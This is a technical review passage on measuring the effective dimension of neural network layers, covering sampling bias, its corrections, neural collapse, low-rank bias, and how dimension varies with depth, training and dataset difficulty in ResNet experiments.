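The 1/*Q* term applies when a researcher records some of the units and wants to know about all of them, as neuroscientists do when they record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network, a researcher can record the whole layer, so only the 1/*P* term remains and the estimated dimension in the example is 40. Keeping the error below 10% then takes about nine times as many inputs as true dimensions, or 450 inputs here.

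The rule assumes that *P*, *Q* and the true value are all large, and that every input produces activations of about the same overall size. If only a tenth of the inputs produce strong activations, 200 inputs cause as much bias as 20 would, and a true value of 50 is measured as about 14.

### Why the bias arises

The participation ratio can be written without eigenvalues. It is the square of the average squared row length, divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows, where each row is the centred representation of one input.

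Suppose a layer has 50 uncorrelated channels, each with a variance of 1. The average squared length of a row is 50, and the square of that average is 2,500. The squared similarity between rows for two different inputs averages 50, so using only those pairs gives the correct effective dimension, 2,500/50 = 50. An average over all pairs also includes each row paired with itself. A row's similarity with itself is its squared length, about 50, so its squared similarity is about 2,500. With 200 inputs, one pair in 200 is of this kind, which raises the average from 50 to about 62 and lowers the ratio to about 40.

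Recording only some of the units causes the same problem. Squaring a similarity multiplies together the contributions of each pair of units, and one in *Q* of these pairs is a unit paired with itself.

The corrected estimate averages only over distinct inputs and, where necessary, distinct units. Centring complicates this because the mean subtracted from each row is computed from all the rows. The corrected formula therefore includes terms with three and four different inputs, and needs at least four inputs. Going through every set of four rows would be slow, so the method computes ordinary sums over all rows and subtracts the terms that use the same row more than once. Its running time grows with the size of the table at the same rate as the naive version's. The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a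 ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

### Tests of the correction

The same paper tested the correction on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and slight noise. One series of trials varied the number of inputs with the number of units fixed at 100, and the other varied the number of units with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected value stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a very small bias when there were few inputs or units. Versions that corrected only for inputs or only for units remained too low. The true value was unknown for four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, but the corrected value changed least as the number of images or recording sites varied.

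The language model test used Llama 3, whose layers have 4,096 units. The inputs were 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese and Kazakh. The researchers measured effective dimension separately for each language and averaged the results. Correcting for a limited sample of units made no difference because they had every unit. Correcting only for the limited sample of inputs therefore worked as well as the full correction.

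They also plotted the value layer by layer using only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The naive value was much too low, but its depth profile had the same overall shape as the corrected one. The parallel-resistor rule explains this. With 48 inputs, true values of 20, 40 and 80 give naive values of about 14, 22 and 30, so the order stays the same but a fourfold difference shrinks to about a twofold one. The corrected profile accordingly showed details that were flattened in the naive one. A small sample can therefore show which layers have higher dimension, provided every layer uses the same inputs, but it gives poor estimates of how much higher.

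### Bias in the entropy formula

This correction does not work for the effective dimension as Janik and Witaszczyk define it, because their definition uses the entropy, which depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues. No average over sets of a fixed number of distinct inputs can give these logarithms exactly. The participation ratio requires only the squares of the eigenvalues, which a researcher can estimate from pairs of inputs.

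The size of the bias is known for one case, from a calculation in quantum physics. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, asked how much entropy one part of a quantum system has on average when the whole is in a random state. *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) notes the close connection between this problem and the covariance matrices of random data. In terms of a neural network layer, Page's result covers *m* directions of equal variance and *n* samples, where *n* is at least *m* and both are large. The entropy then falls short of log *m* by about *m*/2*n*, so

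measured effective dimension ≈ *m* × exp(−*m*/2*n*)

For 50 dimensions and 200 samples, this gives an effective dimension of about 44, compared with a participation ratio of 40. With 50 samples, they would be about 30 and 25. Page's quantum states are complex and activations are real, but according to *Quantum chaos, random matrix theory, and statistical mechanics in two dimensions*, the average density of eigenvalues is the same in both cases, so the average entropy is unchanged.

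Real spectra are not flat. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) finds that the bias of the entropy form is usually downward and shrinks as 1/*n*, but that its size depends on the whole spectrum. With 200 samples, the estimate is only about 2% low for the earlier long-tailed example, which has one strong direction and 100 weak ones, but 12% low for the flat spectrum with 50 directions. Estimates for two layers can therefore have quite different errors even when they use the same inputs.

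One of two possible approximate corrections is to estimate the eigenvalues and put them into the entropy formula. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (Chun, Chung and Lee, 2024) extends the idea of distinct indices to the sums of the cubes, fourth powers and higher powers of the eigenvalues, and an existing algorithm can estimate the eigenvalues from these sums. Weak directions contribute almost nothing to the higher powers, so this method is likely to be least reliable for the smallest eigenvalues.

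The alternative is the jackknife, which combines measurements made with different sample sizes so that their biases nearly cancel. *Estimation of smooth functionals of covariance operators* (2022) studies this approach for smooth functions of a covariance matrix. If the bias is proportional to 1/*n*, doubling the result from all *n* samples and subtracting the result from half of them removes the bias. In Page's example, 200 samples give 44.1 and 100 give 38.9, so the jackknife gives 2 × 44.1 − 38.9 = 49.3, close to the true 50. But the entropy is not smooth where an eigenvalue is zero, so the theory does not guarantee this accuracy for a layer with many very weak directions. A simpler check is to increase the number of inputs and see whether the result levels off.

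### Neighbouring positions are not independent

Sampling bias can matter even in a table with 640,000 rows, because the results above all assume independent rows and positions in the same image are correlated. Neighbouring positions see overlapping patches, and even distant positions share the same lighting and often the same object. In the extreme case where every position in an image has the same activations, 64 positions carry no more information than one, and the bias depends on the number of images.

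The effective number of samples is between the number of images and the number of rows. Averaging over distinct rows doesn't solve this problem, because two rows from the same image can be nearly identical. The correction would have to leave out every pair of rows from the same image.

The issue is minor for Janik and Witaszczyk's measurements. Even if each of 10,000 images counted as only one sample, the error for 64 channels would be below 1% by Page's formula. It could be serious in a study that used only 100 images and relied on their thousands of positions to provide enough samples. Adding images reliably reduces the bias, but using larger images with more positions may not.

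### What a study has to report

Four of the measurements in this section differ in nearly every setting:

| Setting | Janik and Witaszczyk | Whittaker and colleagues | Shenk and colleagues | Llama 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where activations are read | After the skip sum and its ReLU | Output of each of four stages | Before the ReLU | Output of each hidden layer |
| One row | One image position | One image position | One image, averaged over positions | Last token of one sentence |
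| Inputs | Test set | 1,000 held-out images per class | Images seen during training | Up to 483 sentences per language |
| Formula | Entropy | Entropy | 99% threshold, divided by number of channels | Participation ratio, naive and corrected |

A study should also state how many separate images or texts it used, not just how many rows, and whether it centred or rescaled the channels. It should report the image size, because the same filter covers a smaller part of the scene in a larger picture, and the training schedule, which varies between studies. Janik and Witaszczyk trained ResNet-56 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, on every dataset, while Whittaker and colleagues stopped training most of their networks at 99% accuracy, usually after a single epoch. The study should also state how many training runs it used, how much their results varied, and whether it left out any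 that failed to learn the task.

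## How the count changes with depth and during training

A depth profile plots the effective dimension of every layer from input to output. Janik and Witaszczyk plotted these profiles for ResNet-56 networks trained on several image datasets. They also tracked the effective dimension of the last layers during training.

### The profile of ResNet-56

ResNet-56 has an initial convolutional layer followed by three stages of nine cells each. The first stage has 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, and each later stage doubles the number of channels and halves the grid's width and height. On ordinary image datasets such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the effective dimension rose fairly smoothly with depth, then fell just before the output. Networks that memorised random labels had a different profile, which the next section describes.

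The effective dimension cannot exceed the number of channels, which doubles at each stage boundary. Its smooth rise suggests that the layers were not simply filling a fixed share of their channels. The limit could still have kept the effective dimension low in the early layers, since each layer in the first stage has only 16 channels. Training a version with 64 channels in every stage would show how much of the rise comes from the architecture, but Janik and Witaszczyk did not try this with ResNet-56.

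They attribute the rise to the features becoming more abstract as each position covers more of the image. A few numbers, such as the average colour and the direction of an edge, describe most 3 by 3 patches of pixels well. A position in the last stage can depend on a whole wheel or a whole face, and regions that large can contain far more kinds of content.

They think the fall near the output most probably occurs because the network has to merge its features into ten class scores. The nonlinearity entropy also dipped near the output, but much less for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. That fits their explanation, though they did not test it directly by varying the number of classes within one collection.

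### Intrinsic dimension also rises and falls

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found a similar shape with intrinsic dimension, which can measure the dimension of curved surfaces. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, they applied the TwoNN method to 14 standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG-type networks and five ResNets. Each row of their tables held all of a layer's activations for one image, not the channels at one position. They estimated the intrinsic dimension separately for each of the seven largest classes, using 500 images per class, and averaged the results.

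The VGG and ResNet profiles nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth. Intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the network and then declined. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true peaks may be higher. In VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension kept growing after the number of units per layer had begun to shrink, so larger layers alone do not explain the rise.

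At the output, the intrinsic dimension was about 10, which is the minimum number of yes-or-no distinctions needed to tell 1,000 classes apart, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In the last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension measured on about 2,000 training images from all the classes ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower values made fewer mistakes on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between intrinsic dimension and error rate. Yadav found the opposite for the participation ratio, which was higher in more accurate networks, so a conclusion about one kind of dimension may not hold for the other.

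Ansuini and colleagues also computed the threshold count at 90% of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16 it was about 200, while TwoNN gave about 18. To check whether TwoNN had caused the gap by underestimating the dimension, they drew points from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. TwoNN gave a far higher value for these points, and the value kept growing as they added more. The real activations must therefore lie near a surface whose curvature the covariance matrix does not capture.

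The threshold count had roughly the same depth profile in a VGG-16 with random weights as in the trained one, but the TwoNN profile was nearly flat before training and had a pronounced hump afterwards. Without an untrained baseline, a rise and fall in a linear count is therefore weak evidence that training produced that shape. This also applies to the effective dimension, which is a linear count, although the entropy formula applied to channels might separate trained from untrained networks better than a 90% threshold applied to whole layers.

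In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) compared a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 before and after training. For each class, they estimated a local intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours, and a global one from distances along the surface on which the representations lie. Both dimensions rose in the early layers of the trained networks and fell in the last ones. The ReLUs increased the dimension by a factor of 1.16 on average, and multiplication by the weights caused most of the reduction.

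Training slightly raised the local dimension of the early layers and greatly lowered that of the last ones. In the untrained ResNet, the local dimension rose almost all the way to the output, so the fall across the last layers came from training. By contrast, training raised the ResNet's global dimension in every layer, and this dimension rose and then fell with depth both before and after training. Whether training "compresses" a network can therefore depend on the scale at which a researcher measures dimension.

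### A rise caused by one stretched direction

The early rise does not always mean that a network has created new features. Ansuini and colleagues found no such rise in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then trained the network again after adding a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel. The added brightness was unrelated to the digit shown, and it stretched the cloud of images along a single direction. The measured intrinsic dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. The new network still reached about 98% accuracy, but its intrinsic dimension now rose in the first layers before falling.

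Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, regard measured rises in intrinsic dimension near the input as spurious, because a smooth transformation cannot increase the true dimension. If one coordinate of a surface is multiplied by a large factor, the surface becomes so elongated that it looks like a line, and a measurement from a limited number of points gives a dimension of 1. If a layer then shrinks that coordinate, the measured dimension rises, although the surface remains two-dimensional.

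Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task in which each class label generates a few high-level features, each of these generates several lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Different combinations of lower-level features can stand for the same higher-level feature, like synonyms. The networks learned to represent synonyms identically, and the intrinsic dimension fell at every layer. The researchers think it never rose because the artificial data did not vary strongly in directions irrelevant to the task.

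The effective dimension responds strongly to the same kind of stretching. For ten uncorrelated features with a variance of 1 each, it is 10. Multiplying one feature by ten raises its variance to 100 and lowers the effective dimension to 1.6. A layer that undoes the stretching brings it back to 10 without creating any new features. Brightness probably causes some of the early rise in networks for photographs, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

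Unlike the true intrinsic dimension, the effective dimension can also rise because a ReLU bends a flat cloud so that it extends in new directions, as in the disc and ring example. A later linear layer may need exactly these directions. The depth profile alone doesn't show whether a rise comes from this bending or from removing a dominant direction. The largest variance ratio helps distinguish them. It is 92% in the stretched example, and a fall in this ratio as the count rises would point to the removal of a dominant direction.

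### Neural collapse and the final fall

The fall in effective dimension near the output has a theoretical limiting case. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets. They continued training, in most cases for 350 epochs, long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They then examined the last hidden layer, whose activations go directly into the final linear layer.

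They found a pattern they call neural collapse. The activations for all training images of one class converge to a single point, the mean of the class. The class means converge to positions equally far from the overall mean and equally far from each other. Two classes give the ends of a line segment, three give the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four give the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Mathematicians call this shape a simplex.

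The effective dimension of such a cloud follows directly. If there are *K* classes with equal numbers of images, the cloud consists of *K* equally weighted points. After centring, these points span *K* − 1 directions, just as a triangle spans a plane. The arrangement is perfectly symmetric, so every direction within it has the same variance and each variance ratio is 1/(*K* − 1). The entropy is then log(*K* − 1), and

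effective dimension = *K* − 1

The participation ratio gives the same value because the variances are equal. A network that has fully collapsed on ten classes has an effective dimension of 9 in this layer, whether the classes are handwritten digits or photographs of animals and vehicles. For two classes it is always 1. Task difficulty can then affect the effective dimension only in earlier layers or when collapse is incomplete.

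The result depends on several conditions:

- **Balanced classes.** If half the images belong to one of ten classes and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the same ten points give an effective dimension of 7.
- **Enough channels.** A hundred equally spaced points need 99 dimensions, so ResNet-56, with 64 channels in its last stage, cannot reach this arrangement on CIFAR-100.
- **Pooled features.** Neural collapse concerns the activations that enter the final linear layer. In a ResNet, these are averages over all positions of an image. The positions themselves can still vary a great deal within each image.
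- **Training images.** *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones.

Janik and Witaszczyk measured single positions in test images after only 100 epochs, so their last cells need not have an effective dimension near 9, even for ten classes. Neural collapse may explain why the features come together near the output, but it doesn't predict the height of the paper's effective-dimension curve.

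A small amount of variance within classes can change the effective dimension considerably. If ten collapsed classes account for 90% of the variance in a layer with 64 channels, and the other 10% is spread evenly over all 64 directions, the effective dimension is 14 instead of 9. With 1% of the variance left within classes, it is 9.6. A value somewhat above *K* − 1 may reflect leftover variation within classes rather than additional features that distinguish the classes.

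### Fewer directions than classes

Later work found that the count does not always end at *K* − 1. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied a simplified model of the last few layers. The model treats the activations entering these layers as numbers that training can set freely, and it penalises the squared size of these activations and the weights. With two classes or two layers, full neural collapse gives the lowest total loss. They proved that another arrangement gives a lower total loss with at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers.

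With ten classes, the better arrangement can use five features and give each class its own pair, since there are exactly ten ways to choose two items out of five. Every intermediate layer then needs only five directions, whereas full collapse in this model needs ten. Full collapse gives *K* here rather than *K* − 1 because Súkeník and colleagues do not subtract the mean. If the mean is subtracted, as in the formula of Janik and Witaszczyk, the effective dimension of the ten class means is 4, compared with 9 under full collapse, because the five feature values have the same sum for every class and the remaining four directions have equal variance.

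Five directions are too few for the final layer to fit ten class scores, but the last ReLU can add more. Suppose each unit before the ReLU corresponds to one pair of features and computes the sum of the other three features minus the sum of that pair. Its value is −2 for the class with the same pair, 0 for classes that share one feature with the pair, and 2 for the three classes that share none. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, which makes the ten classes' patterns of 0s and 2s linearly independent, so the final layer can give each class its own score.

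The number of features needed grows as the square root of the number of classes. Ten features form 45 pairs, so 45 classes need 10 directions instead of 45.

The penalty on the weights favours this solution because several layers jointly produce the activations. In a simplified version of the model without intermediate ReLUs, the smallest penalty needed to produce a set of activations through *L* layers is proportional to the sum of their singular values, each raised to the power 2/*L*. A direction with a singular value of 16 contributes 16 to this sum when *L* is 2, but only 2 when *L* is 8. As *L* grows, the contribution of every nonzero singular value approaches 1 regardless of its size, so the penalty comes close to counting the directions. Súkeník and colleagues call this effect a low-rank bias. It applies to the arrangement of the class means, and they proved that collapsing each class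 to a point in the last layer remains optimal.

Ordinary training found such solutions. In the simplified model with four layers and ten classes, the intermediate layers had ranks between 5 and 8 after training. Several fully connected layers were then attached to a ResNet-20, and the whole network was trained with a standard weight penalty. The third of five added layers had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. The effective ranks of the five layers on CIFAR-10 were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73. The lowest value was in the third layer, so the count in the last layers of a network does not have to keep falling all the way to the output.

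These experiments minimised squared error, but most image classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which penalises assigning a low probability to the correct class. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proving that the number of non-negligible singular values in the best solution stays below a fixed bound as the number of layers grows. They also argue that training so often ends in full neural collapse because that arrangement is more common among the possible end points than others, including better ones. An effective dimension near *K* − 1 may therefore reflect how training searches for solutions more than what the task requires.

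### Two stages of training

Janik and Witaszczyk also measured the nonlinearity entropy and effective dimension of the last stage of ResNet-56 at intervals from the random starting weights to epoch 100, averaging each over the stage's nine cells. At first, the nonlinearity entropy rose while the effective dimension increased only moderately. Later both rose, and the effective dimension grew much more than before. The first phase was usually short, but its length varied with the image dataset and the starting weights. With random labels it lasted about 30 epochs.

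The channels also began to switch on and off more independently. On CIFAR-10, a normalised measure of how far they switched together fell in proportion to the number of epochs to the power −0.24, so each doubling of the training time cut it by about 15%. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, slowed this decline, changing the exponent to −0.16.

Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and found that, during training, intrinsic dimension rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, it dropped quickly and then slowly increased. This is compatible with Janik and Witaszczyk's result, because they averaged a linear count over a third of the network and used image positions as rows. The claim that dimension rises during training is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the formula.

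### A dip when the loss drops

A different pattern appeared in highway networks, whose layers contain gates that control how much of the input passes through unchanged. Janik and Witaszczyk trained a fully connected highway network with 11 layers of 28 units on MNIST-style classification and measured every layer. Around epoch 7, the layers' effective dimensions dipped together and then recovered, and the error on new images dropped abruptly at about the same time. Janik and Witaszczyk compare the dip to a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water. Changing the depth or width shifted the dips and made them less synchronised.

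The dip did not show up in measurements of ResNet-56, but it did in a small convolutional network trained with a very low learning rate, between about 0.000001 and 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for ResNet-56. The low values were chosen because the transition would otherwise happen almost instantly within the first epoch. ResNet-56 might therefore have a similar dip that measurements taken between epochs would miss.

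They do not give a mechanism. The first useful direction may grow much faster than the others when the network starts to learn. This would lower the effective dimension, as in the stretched example, and it would rise again once the other directions caught up. Tracking the individual variance ratios through the transition would test this.

### The size of the initial weights

A network's initial weights can affect the count long after training has begun. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at each of several time steps. Each network learned to place six plants on a circular dial, then learned a second set of six, then returned to the first. Before training, the researchers multiplied all the weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. They measured dimension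 as the threshold count at 99% of the variance.

Networks with large initial weights kept a high dimension, and the dimension fell sharply as the initial weights were made smaller. All the networks learned both sets of plants to high accuracy, so failure on the task does not explain the difference. In networks with a single group of units, however, small initial weights made the second set more likely to overwrite the first when the two followed very different rules.

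*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiments, calls the two cases "lazy" and "rich" learning. In lazy learning, the large random weights already spread the inputs over many directions, and the network can solve the task by changing the weights only slightly. In rich learning, the random activations are tiny, so the final representation consists mostly of features learned for the task.

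A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the random weights spread the inputs evenly over 11 directions, and training adds a variance of 1 along three of them. If the random part has a standard deviation equal to the scale of the initial weights, the counts are:

| Scale of initial weights | Threshold count at 99% | Entropy form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.5 |
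| 0.001 | 3 | 3.0 |

Training adds the same three features in every row. At a scale of 2, nearly all the counted directions are left over from the random initialization. In the middle row, the 99% threshold used by Korte and colleagues gives these leftover directions more influence on the count than the entropy form does.

As Korte and colleagues note, the experiments do not isolate the effects of dimension, because the scale of the initial weights also changes how quickly and stably a network learns. Their networks had only 50 recurrent units, and the size of the result may differ for a deep convolutional network. Even so, two studies that use the same architecture and data can obtain different dimensions if their initial weights have different scales.

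### Training noise and weight decay

Training can also remove directions that the network does not use. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Each adjustment differs a little from the one the full training set would give, so the weights constantly fluctuate.

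They modelled the jitter as random noise of variance *σ*² added to the output weights of a two-layer network. Averaging the squared error over the noise gives, approximately,

average loss ≈ task loss + *σ*² × sum of squared activations

The extra term penalizes every activation. If the output weights ignore a direction, activity along it adds to the penalty without reducing the task loss, so the best solution has none. Activity along a direction that helps to separate the classes can reduce the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A harder task may therefore keep more directions than an easy one, as a measure of complexity would require. The model is much simpler than real training, where the noise affects all the weights and its components are correlated.

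Weight decay tends to reduce the effective dimension more directly. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, while the gradient of the task loss restores the weights that reduce that loss. The other weights keep shrinking, and so does the variance of the directions they produce.

In Súkeník and colleagues' simplified model with four layers and 15 classes, stronger weight decay led to a lower rank at the end of training. Full neural collapse sometimes occurred with very weak decay but never with very strong decay. Narrow layers and a high learning rate also favoured low ranks. With CIFAR-10 and standard training, only strong weight decay reduced the rank of the class means below ten. They used a value of 0.08, compared with 0.0001 for Janik and Witaszczyk's ResNet-56, but the two networks minimised different losses, so the values are not directly equivalent.

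Comparisons between tasks need the same weight decay and architecture. Janik and Witaszczyk used the same training settings for all the image collections, except that they set weight decay to zero for CIFAR-10 with random labels because they considered memorisation a peculiar task. The missing weight decay could therefore explain some of the difference they found between memorising labels and recognising images.

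## One network trained on image datasets of different difficulty

Janik and Witaszczyk trained a ResNet-56 on each dataset with the same settings, except that they switched off weight decay for random labels. They used stochastic gradient descent for 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 80 and again at epoch 90. These settings are typical for CIFAR-10, but they kept them for much simpler datasets so that any difference in effective dimension would come from the learning task. For each dataset, they trained five networks from different random starting weights.

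### The datasets and their tiled versions

The comparison includes MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and KMNIST (classical Japanese characters), each with ten classes. Their images are 28 pixels wide, but this ResNet-56 takes colour images 32 pixels wide, so Janik and Witaszczyk placed each image at a random position in a 32 by 32 square and added random colour noise to the object. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images already have the right format.

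To make the tasks harder, they also cut each image into 16 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, shuffled the tiles and rotated each by a random multiple of 90 degrees. They drew the shuffle and the rotations once and applied the same ones to every image in a dataset.

Tiling loses no information, because reversing the shuffle restores the image. Small patterns mostly survive. A 3 by 3 patch fits inside the image at 900 positions, and at 576 of them (64%) it lies within a single tile, so only its location and angle change. For 7 by 7 patches, the share is 9%. A stroke that crosses several tiles breaks into pieces at different places and angles, and artificial edges appear where unrelated tiles meet. Sliding one filter across the image also helps less, because the angle of a stroke now depends on which tile it falls in.

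Tiling doesn't change the effective dimension of the raw pixels, because the activation matrix has one row per position and tiling only reorders the rows, so any difference must arise inside the network.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tested how much this kind of damage matters. Applying one fixed shuffle to all the pixels of CIFAR-10 reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 88.9% to 57.3%. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, scored 59.3% with or without the shuffle. On MNIST, the convolutional network lost only about one percentage point. Ivan also shuffled whole tiles without rotating them, and shuffling tiles of 8 by 8 pixels reduced accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10.

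Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured difficulty by the number of adjustable parameters a network needs. They trained the weights only within a random subspace, which they enlarged until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. The small convolutional network LeNet needed 290 parameters on MNIST. With the pixels of every image shuffled in the same way, it needed 1,400, while a fully connected network needed 750 in both cases. Shuffling therefore makes the dataset harder only for networks that rely on local structure. A higher effective dimension on tiled images likewise measures difficulty for ResNet-56, which weakens Janik and Witaszczyk's suggestion that such measurements characterise the dataset itself.

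### The ordering of the datasets

To compare datasets, Janik and Witaszczyk averaged the effective dimension over the nine cells of the last stage after 100 epochs. Coloured MNIST had the lowest value, followed by KMNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The tiled versions had higher values than the originals, and the nonlinearity entropy rose as well.

Whittaker and colleagues later wrote that the same ordering holds for the sum of the effective dimensions over all layers, and called it a "qualitative validation" of the measure. The average and the sum can rank datasets differently because the average leaves out 18 of the 27 cells that the sum includes. For example, a dataset that raises the dimension only in the last stage could rank higher by the average than by the sum.

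The order matches what Janik and Witaszczyk call the "intuitive difficulty" of the datasets. They didn't compare it with a measured difficulty, but published error rates provide a rough check. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* and *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* both report results for an 18-layer ResNet of the same type:

| Dataset | Test error |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.44% |
| KMNIST | 2.18% |
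| FashionMNIST | 4.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.50% |

The first two figures come from *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (2018), which introduced KMNIST, and the others from *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), which used ordinary training as a baseline for a new method. They support the ordering, but the order of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 depends on the network. A ResNet-56 had an error of 4.39% on FashionMNIST and 5.31% on CIFAR-10, while a 110-layer version with a slightly different design had 5.11% and 4.80%. The error also depends on training. Without random flips and crops of the training images, the 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 was 11.31%.

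A network can also make errors for reasons other than having too few features. Ivan found that his network often confused shirts with T-shirts, coats and pullovers in FashionMNIST. Some of these images may not contain enough information to determine the label, in which case extra features would not help.

The parameter counts of Li and colleagues separate the easiest and hardest of the four ten-class datasets more clearly. LeNet needed about 2,900 parameters to exceed 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten times as many as for MNIST, even though the required accuracy was much lower on CIFAR-10.

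### What differs between the datasets

Even if the ordering by difficulty is right, it doesn't show that difficulty causes the higher dimension. Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes both the images and the labels. Photographs contain more kinds of local pattern than digits, and a network with random weights might already give them a higher effective dimension. Janik and Witaszczyk's training curves start from untrained networks, but their comparison of datasets uses only the final values. Subtracting each dataset's untrained value would show how much of the ordering comes from training.

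The tiled versions are a cleaner comparison because the labels stay the same. But tiling adds artificial edges to the images, which might raise the dimension even in an untrained network.

CIFAR-100 also has more classes than CIFAR-10. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) varied the number of classes within a single dataset and recorded the first layer from which a linear classifier could reach 95% of the whole network's accuracy. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, this was layer 9 for three or five classes and layer 17 for all ten. With 30, 50 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it moved only from layer 30 to layer 31. The number of classes can therefore change how a network uses its depth, although the size of the effect varies. It can't explain the ordering from MNIST to CIFAR-10, since those four datasets all have ten classes.

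Training every network for the same number of epochs could also affect the result. A network probably learns coloured digits within a few epochs, which leaves most of the 100 for weight decay to keep shrinking directions the network doesn't need. A network learning CIFAR-10 has less time left for this. Stopping every network at the same training accuracy would test whether the gap between datasets depends on the schedule.

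### Random labels

In one experiment, Janik and Witaszczyk gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label and left the images unchanged, so the network had to memorise ten arbitrary groups of images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had introduced this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) to show that ordinary networks can fit labels that follow no rule. One of their networks fit every random training label but scored 9.78% on new images, about the rate of guessing.

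About one random label in ten is right by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains why keeping these labels matters. If every image had to receive a wrong label, the label "cat" would mean that the image doesn't show a cat, and a network could learn from that instead of only memorising.

The effective dimension is computed without the labels, so the labels can change it only by changing the trained weights. Three of Janik and Witaszczyk's five networks learned the random labels, reaching training accuracies of 93.68%, 98.40% and 99.10%. The other two reached only 24.17% and 33.62% after 100 epochs.

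The successful networks had a low effective dimension in the earlier stages and a high one in the last stage, whereas on ordinary datasets it rose smoothly. The failed networks had much lower values, especially in the last stage. In the comparison of datasets, the two groups were at opposite extremes.

The result for the successful networks fits the idea that harder tasks need more features. A network that recognises trucks can ignore most differences between two trucks, but if one is randomly labelled "bird" and the other "ship", the network has to keep some detail that distinguishes them. Memorisation also took far more parameters than recognition in an experiment by Li and colleagues, where a fully connected network needed about 190,000 parameters to memorise random labels for 50,000 MNIST images and 750 to learn the real labels.

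The failed networks had the same architecture, task and training settings as the successful ones and differed only in their random initialization, so their low dimension reflects what they had learned, not how hard the task was. A low value can mean either that a task is easy or that the network hasn't learned it, so researchers need to report accuracy alongside dimension.

### The missing weight decay

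Switching off weight decay for this task probably raised the effective dimension. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that stronger weight decay lowers the effective rank of a network's weight matrices. If a layer's weight matrix has only a few significant directions, its outputs before the ReLUs are applied can have only that many too.

*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) proves a related result for networks whose hidden activations form tight clusters. A simplified version of the argument starts from a network that training no longer changes. At this point, the pull of weight decay exactly balances the gradient of the task loss:

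*λW* = −gradient

Here *W* is a layer's weight matrix and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. Each training image adds a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, formed from the layer's input for that image and an error signal. If all the images in a class produce the same input to the layer, their contributions add up to a matrix of rank 1. With ten classes, the gradient then has rank at most 10, and so does *W*. When *λ* is zero, the equation no longer constrains *W*, and directions from the random initialization can remain.

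The missing weight decay therefore biases the comparison towards the result that Janik and Witaszczyk found. It doesn't explain the gap between the successful and failed networks, because both groups were trained without it. It also doesn't easily explain why the successful networks had a low dimension in the earlier stages, where weight decay was also missing.

Training on the true CIFAR-10 labels without weight decay would measure the bias directly. Training on random labels with weight decay might also be possible, since Zhang and colleagues found that two types of network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, though AlexNet did not.

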